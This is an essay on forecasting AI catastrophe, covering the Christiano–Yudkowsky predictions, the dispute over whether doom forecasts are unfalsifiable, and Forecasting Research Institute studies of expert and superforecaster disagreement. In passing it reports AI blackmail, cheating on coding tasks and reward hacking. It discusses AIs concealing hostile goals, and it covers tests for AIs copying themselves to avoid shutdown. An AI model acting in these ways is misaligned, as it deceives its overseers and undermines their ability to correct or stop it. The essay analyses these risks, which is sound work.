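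Christiano also said he would be impressed, in Yudkowsky's favour, if AI could fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving it was still small, or if AI could run a factory that builds factories but had only very mild effects on the economy. Investment in AI is now enormous, which rules out the first unless investment collapses. This should count slightly in Christiano's favour, since his view required heavy investment before AGI, while Yudkowsky's only permitted it. No such factory exists yet, so the second possibility remains open.

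### Christiano's forecasts for 2024

In November 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano what he expected of translation and self-driving cars in 2024. Christiano answered on the spot and warned that his forecasts would be easy to beat because he wasn't giving them much thought. These forecasts are the closest either man came to producing a list of dated predictions.

| Forecast for 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|
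| Real-time text translation about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person typing quickly | Broadly right for widely spoken languages |
| Spoken translation also available, but not a standard part of video calls | Mostly right, though several services offered translated captions |
| Google well ahead of its competitors in translation | Doubtful, since chatbots from several companies translated very well |
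| One chance in three that Tesla has full self-driving | It did not, as drivers still had to supervise the car |
| If Tesla fails, a 10% chance that its rival Waymo operates in about half of the big US cities | It did not, and served the public in only a few |

Christiano did reasonably well. He gave 60% (2/3 × 0.9) to what happened, which was that Tesla had no full self-driving and Waymo had not spread to half of the big cities. His worst forecast may be the one about Google, in which he expected a familiar leader to stay ahead.

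But we can't tell much from the table about who was the better forecaster, because Yudkowsky gave no probabilities of his own. The two seem to have largely agreed on translation. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 must understand enough of what it read to translate very well, if someone could find out how to use that knowledge. Christiano described what he called a boring route to the same result, in which a company trains a big language model and then refines it on a smaller amount of high-quality translation. Language models did become excellent translators, much as both had imagined. They had also agreed that good machine translation might make little money, Christiano because Google would give it away and Yudkowsky because competition would keep prices down.

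In the same conversation, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if 2022 to 2024 looked exactly like Christiano's median predictions. Christiano did not understand the question and asked for something about 2024 to forecast instead. A single percentage from Yudkowsky on self-driving cars would have been enough to score the two against each other. If Yudkowsky had given the actual outcome a 40% chance, Christiano would have gained 0.58 bits, more than he probably lost on the Riemann proof.

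## Whether predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable

Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff, and he also thinks that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. Critics call this prediction unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could refute it. Some who share his worry have answered with the symmetry argument, which Christiano used in 2021 to defend himself against Yudkowsky.

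### The charge

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts the economic effects of AI, accused MIRI of making unfalsifiable predictions in 2024, when the institute published a new strategy for persuading the public that AI development should stop. He thought several people there believed that catastrophe this century was more than 80% likely without a global pause, while he put the probability below 20%. He summarised their argument in four steps: someone will build an AGI that is a single agent with its own long-term values, it will improve itself until it can do almost anything, its values will be almost unrelated to those its makers tried to instil, and it will therefore kill everyone.

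Barnett thought that anyone whose model supported such sweeping claims with high confidence should almost certainly be able to predict something new about the world before the catastrophe. He knew of no major prediction of this kind that MIRI had got right in twenty years. Raising a probability from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, which takes 4 bits of evidence. Barnett couldn't see where MIRI had got that evidence.

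Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a similar charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and Soares published that year. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They accept that it would be unreasonable to ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But the book's theory is about what training does to an AI, so they think it should have consequences for AIs already trained. If it has consequences only for future superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

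They also write that the theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. This undercuts the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, because a theory that predicts something about today's AIs is testable, and by their account it has done poorly. Barnett and colleagues try to cover both possibilities by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret their old claims when new evidence comes in or made them too vague to begin with. If the theory made a prediction that failed, we should lower our confidence in it, but if it was too vague to fail, we only lack a reason to raise our confidence.

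### Falsifiability as a relation between two views

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher who describes his views as a less extreme version of MIRI's, replied that no theory is unfalsifiable by itself. He argued that calling theory X unfalsifiable can only be shorthand for saying that X and some rival Y make the same predictions, in which case Y is just as unfalsifiable. He thought Barnett should instead say that he found catastrophe less plausible to begin with and expected nothing to happen that would change his mind. A commenter had made the same argument in 2023 on the LessWrong post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*. The commenter was very probably Kokotajlo, since the commenter mentioned having published a scenario of AI's future two years earlier, as Kokotajlo had.

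Martin Randall, another LessWrong user, defended the ordinary definition, by which a theory is falsifiable if some observation could logically contradict it. Randall compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he will not. Only the second is falsifiable, because it would be refuted if Jesus came tomorrow, while no number of days without his coming would refute the first.

Kokotajlo answered that a believer must assign some small probability to the prophecy coming true tomorrow, so each uneventful day counts slightly against it. How much it counts depends on what the believer has said about the date. A believer who spreads the probability evenly over the next hundred years will have scored one bit worse than the denier after fifty uneventful years, but if the believer gives no dates, the loss can't be measured. The same is true of a prediction that AI will kill everyone.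 Yudkowsky and Soares's version is also conditional on someone building a superintelligence, so years in which nobody does can't count against it.

Randall's other example has three theories about the colour of the sky. One implies that it is green, one that it is not green, and a permissive theory that it could be either. By the ordinary definition, looking at the sky can refute either of the first two theories, but never the permissive one. Probabilities give a fuller answer. Suppose an onlooker starts with equal confidence in each theory, then looks up and sees blue.

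| Theory | Confidence before | Chance it gave to "not green" | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 33.3% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Not green | 33.3% | 99% | 66.0% |
| Permissive | 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% |

The permissive theory's probability ends where it started, which is presumably why the theory seems unfalsifiable. But its odds have risen by a factor of 50 against the green theory and fallen by a factor of 2 against the not-green theory. Whether its odds against the not-green theory keep falling depends on what "could be either" means. If it means that each day's colour is like a fresh coin toss, ten blue days favour the not-green theory by a factor of more than 900. If it means that the sky has one fixed colour which the theory leaves open, its holder will also expect blue from the second day on, and the factor stays at about 2.

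Kokotajlo pointed out that the permissive theory also has another kind of rival. Someone may reject all the reasoning behind it and still think that the sky could be any colour. Looking at the sky will never help decide between this person and someone who accepts the theory. He thinks people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect the same AI but no catastrophe are in this position.

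He also objected that the ordinary definition would make modern cosmology unfalsifiable, because cosmological theories allow a tiny chance that a mind forms at random with false memories of any observation. Randall replied that cosmologists just assume they are not such minds. Randall's better point was that a theory takes less risk than its rivals if it makes no new predictions and permits everything they permit. The symmetry argument requires the two views to give equal probabilities, and it fails if one view merely permits more than the other.

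This probably applies to the 2025 dispute. Barnett and colleagues think that training mostly produces the behaviour it aims at and that companies can fix the exceptions. They would struggle to explain it if AIs became harder to control with each new version. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept either result more easily, so they should get less credit than their critics for each year in which AIs become easier to control.

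### Failed prophets

*OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* asked for a claim about controlling AI that optimists and MIRI would disagree on, and on which OpenAI could publicly stake its reputation. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn answered that nobody needed OpenAI for this, because people worried about AI could make surprising predictions themselves, other than that everyone will die.

As 1a3orn understood it, MIRI claimed to be more than 99% sure of doom because of a deep insight into the nature of intelligence. 1a3orn argued that such an insight should also yield some precise predictions about earlier events, and that it would be an "immense red flag" if it did not. For example, someone who foresees an asteroid impact should be able to say where in the sky to look for the asteroid, and someone who foresees God's wrath should be able to produce a miracle before the rest of us repent.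 According to 1a3orn, people who didn't insist on this in the past would have sold everything they owned for no reason, or joined a cult.

We can estimate how much a prophet's lack of earlier successes should count against them. Suppose that one in a hundred people who announce a catastrophe has a sound theory. Sound theories produce a surprising early success 60% of the time, and unsound ones do so 5% of the time by luck. A prophet with an early success then has about an 11% chance of being right, and one without has a 0.4% chance. The chance was only 1% before we considered early successes, so most of our disbelief comes from how rare sound theories are. If sound theories of this type produce early successes only 10% of the time, the lack of one lowers the chance only from 1% to 0.95%.

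Defenders of the prediction dispute both the 1% and the 60%. In 2023 someone, probably Kokotajlo, compared AI to the fire in a well-known cartoon of a dog in a burning room. People who warned the dog also predicted that the fire would grow and the room would get hotter, and they were right. Their warning was falsifiable relative to the view that the fire would go out, but not relative to the view that it would grow and somehow spare the dog. He thought the real disagreement was whether AI is more like a fire or more like the wrath of God.

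Neither the fire nor divine wrath is a fair comparison for AI catastrophe. We believe the warning about the fire because many earlier fires have killed people, whereas no superintelligence has yet killed anyone. But AI exists and is becoming more capable, and anyone can examine the argument that it will be dangerous. Most prophets of divine wrath could not offer this much support for their predictions. It seems reasonable to start with a probability of AI catastrophe well above 1% and well below the probability we would give to the warning about the fire.

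### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky answers the charge by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he described the underlying method as trying to ask whether a possibility is allowed or prohibited, instead of what will happen. A few propositions about the future seem to him bound to be true, but he thinks these should be rare. Someone who reasons this way might be nearly certain of one outcome but able to predict almost nothing about next year. Barnett called Yudkowsky's answer a cop-out because the near future is usually easier to predict than the distant future.

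Some clear cases support Yudkowsky's side. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Nobody can foresee the moves the chess program Stockfish will make, but it will certainly beat any human. Chemists can often predict a reaction's stable end state without being able to observe the unstable states along the way.

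However, people had tested all of these predictions many times before becoming so confident. Physicists measured the half-life on other atoms, and Stockfish has a long record of wins. Barnett accepted the chemical example for a similar reason, but he had seen no compelling argument that AGI leads to one predictable state however people develop it, let alone one in which everyone is dead. He found the chess comparison hard to interpret. It seems to require that all of humanity plays as one side and all AIs as the other, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the AIs want to win.

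The climate is a more instructive case, and both sides use it. Defenders of Yudkowsky point out that we can say something about the climate of 2100 but not about the weather in two months. *Falsificationism is false* quotes Jussim arguing the opposite, that a model which predicts severe warming in 200 years should be "even better" at predicting it 5, 10 or 20 years ahead. Suppose the world warms by 0.2 degrees per decade and single years vary around the trend by about 0.1 degrees. The chance of a year being warmer than this one is then about 76% five years from now, over 99% in twenty years, and practically 100% in fifty. So on this question Jussim is wrong, and the distant future is easier to predict. But anyone who is certain about fifty years must also be nearly certain about twenty, and we can check the twenty-year prediction in time.

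As a LessWrong commenter rightly pointed out, someone with a theory about a later time can't answer every question about earlier times, but can usually answer the questions the theory is about. An astronomer who expects an asteroid impact may not know the asteroid's colour, but can say where it will be next month. It would be odd if a forecast for 2100 implied nothing about 2040 and 2070.

Yudkowsky could reply that AI is an exception, because an AI with hostile goals has no reason to reveal them until it can win. Another commenter argued that AI is dangerous largely because the harmful patterns have no early warning signs. If this is true, it would explain why nobody has made a striking early prediction. It would also move the 60% in the earlier calculation towards 10%, so the lack of such predictions would no longer count against the theory, though it wouldn't count in its favour either.

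Endpoints are also much easier to predict if we only ask what is possible. Centuries before anyone built an aeroplane, Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that human flight was possible, and we can likewise infer from human brains that intelligence is possible. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but said that this is a very different claim from an 80% chance of doom.

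### Predictions that did take a risk

The other answer is that people who worried about AI made risky predictions, and that these came true. The reply to 1a3orn lists several from around 2013. These people predicted that AGI would come within our lifetimes, perhaps in ten to twenty years, and that there would probably be no further "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse. They expected AI to be a unified system that acts as an agent, while others expected a collection of separate tools. They also predicted that companies and countries would race to build it and sacrifice safety in the process.

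Another commenter objected that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made the main predictions in the 1990s. The objection is serious because Kurzweil is an optimist. If he expected the same kind of AI and thought it would turn out well, its arrival can't be evidence for Yudkowsky's view over his. But its arrival can still raise the probability of a catastrophe, as an example with three views shows.

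| View | Confidence before | Chance it gave to rapid progress | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI for a long time | 80% | 10% | 33% |
| AGI soon, and it goes well | 15% | 80% | 50% |
| AGI soon, and it kills everyone | 5% | 80% | 17% |

The onlooker still thinks a good outcome is three times as likely as a catastrophe if AGI comes soon. But the onlooker's probability of catastrophe has more than tripled, because the main competitor of both views did badly. Kokotajlo is frustrated that the charge of unfalsifiability overlooks this. As he tells it, MIRI said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, and everyone else denied both. Later everyone else conceded that AGI was coming, but dismissed the rest of MIRI's prediction as unfalsifiable.

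Some of the successful predictions were less risky than they look. Randall found claims in a 2007 MIRI post, "The Power of Intelligence", that an AI could earn money, be charismatic, and prove the Riemann hypothesis. An AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis, but if none had done so by 2026, nobody would have concluded that an AI never could. These predictions could come true but had no deadline by which they could fail, like the prophecy that Jesus will return. They deserve credit mainly in comparison with the view that machines would never do such things.

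Yudkowsky also made riskier predictions that look wrong. Critics say he expected a small group to write the code of a self-improving AI, dismissed neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. 1a3orn reread one of his long essays and found that it treated clever algorithms as the path to intelligence. The reply was that better algorithms have produced about half of recent progress. The post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* described the negative side of his record because newcomers seemed to know only his contributions.

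Such failures show that Yudkowsky did make predictions that could be proved wrong, so critics can't cite them and also say that he never predicts anything. How much they count against his prediction of catastrophe depends on whether that prediction relied on the same picture of intelligence. The argument that trained AIs will have strange goals doesn't assume that a small group could build AGI or that AGI would need little computing power. The argument that one AI will suddenly outgrow all others depended more on that picture of intelligence.

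Barnett doesn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, although they resemble MIRI's, because Kokotajlo has published detailed forecasts for the next several years. This suggests that the charge is partly about how people behave. Kokotajlo thinks it should be used that way, to judge whether someone looks for chances to bet or, like a fortune-teller, avoids every prediction that a rival wouldn't also make. He considers MIRI better on this than the average intellectual, but worse than some others who work on AI risk. Good forecasts of AI progress are a reason to take a forecaster seriously, but Barnett could have made the same forecasts.

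### What today's AIs can show

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing systems in an online appendix. Their examples include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, an earlier Claude model regularly cheating on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users to delusion. They write that the list looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are distinctly human, so they are better evidence for human drives.

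One LessWrong commenter answered that OpenAI's GPT-4o had an unexplained obsession with spirals, which humans don't have. But neither side had said beforehand which misbehaviour would count as alien. Blackmail learned from human writing seems about equally likely on both theories, so it is little evidence for either. Whether the misbehaviour is alien or humanlike may not matter much. Someone reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the EA Forum in January 2026, and a reader there thought that one superintelligent human would also carry a high risk of disaster.

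The cheating is also weak evidence for anyone's foresight. Another EA Forum reader pointed out that researchers already knew, before MIRI existed, that AIs would exploit badly designed rewards. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away from it, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

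Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its goals because its makers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that we could reason this way about anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence we rightly find this implausible. However, we are right to find it implausible only because we have met many colleagues and almost none were poisoners. We have no such experience of AIs that were able to take over and chose not to.

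Suppose that weak AIs have a 90% chance of behaving well if they have hidden alien goals, and a 99% chance if training works. Good behaviour then favours the theory that training works by a factor of 1.1, or about 0.14 bits. Millions of friendly conversations don't each contribute another factor of 1.1, because they all result from the same training.

More informative evidence could come from AIs strong enough to resist control in some situations but too weak to defeat everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one try, since every method has to be developed on AIs that can't kill us and then work on one that can. Barnett and colleagues see a long continuum between those two kinds of AI. They place Microsoft in the middle, because nobody could easily shut the company down and it couldn't easily take over the world. While AIs are in that range, people could observe problems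 and correct them. A LessWrong commenter answered that, however gradual the approach, some AI will eventually be the first able to do enormous harm.

Both claims may be correct. But if AIs spend years in the middle range, their behaviour there should reveal a lot about whose theory of training is right. So whether anyone can test the prediction of catastrophe in time depends on how sudden the takeoff is. A critic who expects a gradual takeoff should also expect better tests of Yudkowsky's theory than today's AIs provide.

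### Confidence without a test

An untested theory may well be true. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* gives the example of atomism, which was unfalsifiable for most of its history because atoms were far too small to detect. This was a proper reason for concern, but dismissing atomism as pseudoscience would have been a mistake. One LessWrong commenter noted that being unfalsifiable can't be evidence that a theory is false, since the denial of an unfalsifiable theory is usually unfalsifiable too, and they can't both be false.

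If a prediction of catastrophe can't be tested, that does limit what can justify high confidence in it. Another commenter argued that if MIRI had grown more certain because of what it observed, then other observations would have made it less certain, so its theory must have been testable. If no observation would have lowered its confidence, none can have raised it. A reader of the 2025 essay suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't have changed their minds if all the examples of misbehaving chatbots had been missing. If so, the examples shouldn't make anyone else more confident either.

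Confidence can also grow through reasoning alone. An AI researcher who replied to Barnett compared this to a mathematician who doesn't know something one day and knows it the next, without having observed anything new. On the EA Forum, several readers complained that Barnett and colleagues demanded experiments where a logical argument might be enough. Such arguments can improve under criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced humans with a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Their critics answer that evolution could only select genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network. A reader replied that engineers make those adjustments through a scoring rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA, so they may have less fine control than this contrast suggests.

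But this isn't a proof, and uncertainty accumulates with each step. If each of the four steps in Barnett's summary is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 66% likely. For the conclusion to be 80% likely, each step has to be almost 95% likely. Soares is said to think that there are many separate routes to catastrophe, which would make catastrophe more likely. Three independent routes with a 50% chance each give a combined probability of 87.5%. But if all the routes depend on the same assumption about how training works, their combined probability can't be higher than the probability of that assumption.

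The same limits apply to people who are confident that nothing will go wrong. In the EA Forum discussion, one participant put the chance that a single AI or human would come to dominate all others within ten years below 0.001%, but called the figure just a guess. Moving from 1% to 0.001% takes 10 bits of evidence, compared with 4 bits to move from Barnett's 20% to the 80% he attributed to MIRI.

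## Structured searches for near-term questions that divide forecasters

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet by talking for a few days about whatever questions occurred to them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has since searched more systematically. Its search involved more people and used a formula to rank about 250 candidate questions. It grew out of a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about the risk of human extinction.

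### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or similar threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

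The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a broader category of catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. But the two groups often agreed about AI in the short run. Experts expected an AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

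Some readers thought the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before the tournament. Others complained that few of the experts knew much about machine learning, or that discussion had dwindled. The institute designed a second project partly to test these explanations.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the institute ran in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The organisers expected each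 of them to put the chance above 10%. They first looked for these participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read background material and questioned outside experts on AI risk.

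The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two groups' odds fell from about 330 to about 210, so the gap narrowed by 0.7 of its 8.4 bits over two months of work. Even this may overstate the effect of the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

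Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because in a final survey each group could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader on the EA Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary included nothing like the first claim on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own list began with the claim that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side apparently treated the outcome it expected as the default and asked the other to justify any departure from it.

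Such small changes in belief are not unusual among scholars who work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars usually had new experimental results to argue about, whereas the forecasters in 2023 were waiting for evidence that would come in 2030.

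### Calculating what an answer is worth

Every two weeks, the organisers picked about eleven of the most promising cruxes and asked every forecaster to spend about ten minutes on each. This produced 33 questions. The forecasters then spent about an hour on each of four more questions. All but one of the 37 would have an answer by 2030.

For each question, participants gave the probability of a yes and the probability of an AI catastrophe given a yes. The organisers worked out the remaining number. Suppose Alice gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and that a catastrophe would then be 28% likely. Her probability of a catastrophe if AI doesn't do this must be

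(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 0.157

Rosenberg and colleagues then calculate the "value of information", which is the improvement Alice expects in her logarithmic score if she learns the answer. If the answer is yes, her probability of the catastrophe rises from 20% to 28% and she expects to gain 0.026 bits. If it is no, her probability falls to 15.7% and she expects to gain 0.009 bits. The average, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, is 0.015 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give her 0.72 bits, so this question provides about 2% of that. That was enough to put it among the concerned group's better questions.

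The "value of discrimination" is a separate measure of how much closer two people expect their forecasts to be after learning the answer to a question. For example, Alice gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think it is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know what happened to growth, they will agree almost completely. This question achieves 99% of the highest possible value.

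The growth question would also make a good bet, with a likelihood ratio of 44 if the growth happens and 1.8 if it doesn't. But a bet requires only that Alice and Bob give growth different probabilities. The value of discrimination also depends on what each of them would conclude about catastrophe, which they don't have to state in order to bet. The 2023 forecasts show how often a question makes a good bet but has a low value of discrimination, or the reverse.

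| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk (if yes / if no) | Sceptics' risk (if yes / if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government requires testing of AI before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds on AI risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
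| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row aren't exactly consistent with each other. If all eleven members of a group answered, the group's median is a single person's answer.

Mandatory testing would have been an excellent bet, with the concerned group gaining 3 bits if it happened and the sceptics gaining 2.2 bits if it didn't. But the median person in either group would have learned nothing about catastrophe from the result. Unlike Christiano and Yudkowsky, these two groups had plenty to bet on. The symmetry argument doesn't apply to them, because their near-term predictions differ and one side will eventually have the better record. By their own account, however, most of those results would barely change what they think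 about 2100.

The mathematics question is strange because the sceptics thought a yes was twice as likely as the concerned group did. If the results of 2026 meet the question's terms, the sceptics gain one bit for foreseeing a breakthrough in AI. The concerned group had said that such a breakthrough would make it slightly less worried.

### The best question closed a twentieth of the gap

The best question for bringing the groups together asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the expected gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

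This question came out best because the answer mattered to both sides. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, and a yes would raise their estimate tenfold. A no would reassure the concerned group a little, because these abilities would not have appeared despite several more years of progress.

The institute has also suggested asking how much each group would move if the other were right about the chance of a yes. The medians allow a rough calculation. If the concerned group's 25% is correct, the sceptics' average estimate after the answer will be

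0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.10% ≈ 0.33%

If the sceptics' 1% is correct, the concerned group's average will fall by half a percentage point, to about 22.8%, and the two groups will still be far apart.

This is partly arithmetic, since someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. The institute also suspects that people who disagree greatly will rarely find one question that settles the matter, because if it existed they would already disagree less. The growth example has such a question, but only because Alice and Bob disagreed about growth as sharply as they did about catastrophe. Two groups whose final odds differ 210-fold would need a near-term question with a similar gap. The largest ratio between their medians on any of the 37 questions was 45, on a question about a series of AI accidents that kill growing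 numbers of people.

Each individual's best question did somewhat better. At least half the sceptics had a question worth 9.5% or more of a perfect answer, and at least half the concerned participants had one worth 5.3% or more. But the most informative questions were mostly different for the two groups. Concerned participants learned most from questions about alignment research and war, and sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and AI seeking power.

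Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. Sceptics said their forecast would move to 1% if superforecasters as a group became more worried, and to 0.02% if superforecasters didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because trusted people would change their minds only in response to surprising new information. Following trusted people is reasonable for a single forecaster, but it doesn't identify what information would change their minds, and if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group could take a long time to update.

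Six questions were worth nothing to the median person in either group. One asked whether American economic growth, which people often propose as a test, would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Another asked whether AI would write five published review articles and five top-ten apps without human help. The only question that ran beyond 2030 asked about explosive growth by 2070. It was worth 9% as much as a perfect answer to the concerned group, far more than any question for 2030, but almost nothing to the sceptics.

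### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about the next century

The groups gave similar probabilities to several near-term events, such as a solution to the alignment problem by 2030 (5% each) and a conflict between China and Taiwan (30% and 25%). Perhaps surprisingly, they also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group).

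The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would lead to at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. But the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

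The sceptics therefore seem to expect AI to surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking, and people to remain in charge for centuries afterwards. The institute lists the reasons for this gap as an open question. Some sceptics thought physical abilities would matter too, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The sceptics are making a strong prediction about the decades after such AI arrives, and the concerned group predicts the opposite. A question ending in 2030 could test this only if powerful AI came first.

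Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of more intelligent species such as humans. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One EA Forum reader suggested that people who predict a break with history have to argue this way. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was an extremely strong sign against it. The strength of that reply depends on how well those people have forecast AI.

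### Who was right about AI by 2025

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results. Three of these concern the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts).

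| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The ratios multiply to 65, or 6 bits in the experts' favour. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and counting them as one surprise reduces the experts' advantage to about 1.5 bits. Both groups did badly in absolute terms. Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16% for the medal were both well above the superforecasters' figure, although Yudkowsky had assumed in 2021 that a superforecaster could give much the same numbers as Christiano.

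An earlier experiment had found the same weakness. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The AI experts improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating it.

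These results don't show that the experts are better forecasters in general. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Experts did worse on climate technology, where progress was slow. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also too optimistic about hydrogen costs. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and in AI they happened to be right.

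Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a good deal, but still didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. This is only a limited success for the method Christiano favours, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, where Yudkowsky would also have extended the trends.

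The institute also checked whether people with better short-run records tended to hold a particular view of long-run risk, which no bet between two people could reveal. The correlations were all close to zero. If accurate forecasters had tended to share a view, others would have had some reason to move towards it. But the accuracy scores combined forecasts about AI with forecasts about nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, so they would hide any link between understanding AI and worrying about it. On the four AI results alone, the group that gave AI extinction the higher probability did better, but two groups are far too few to establish a correlation, and they differ in many other ways.

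### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported few differences between experts and superforecasters, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. By spring 2026 this gap had shrunk. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference from 0.36 to 0.17.

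The same survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens this century, the experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Answering such a question partly means forecasting other people's opinions, which can cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report after a reader found an error in how it presented a question of this kind.

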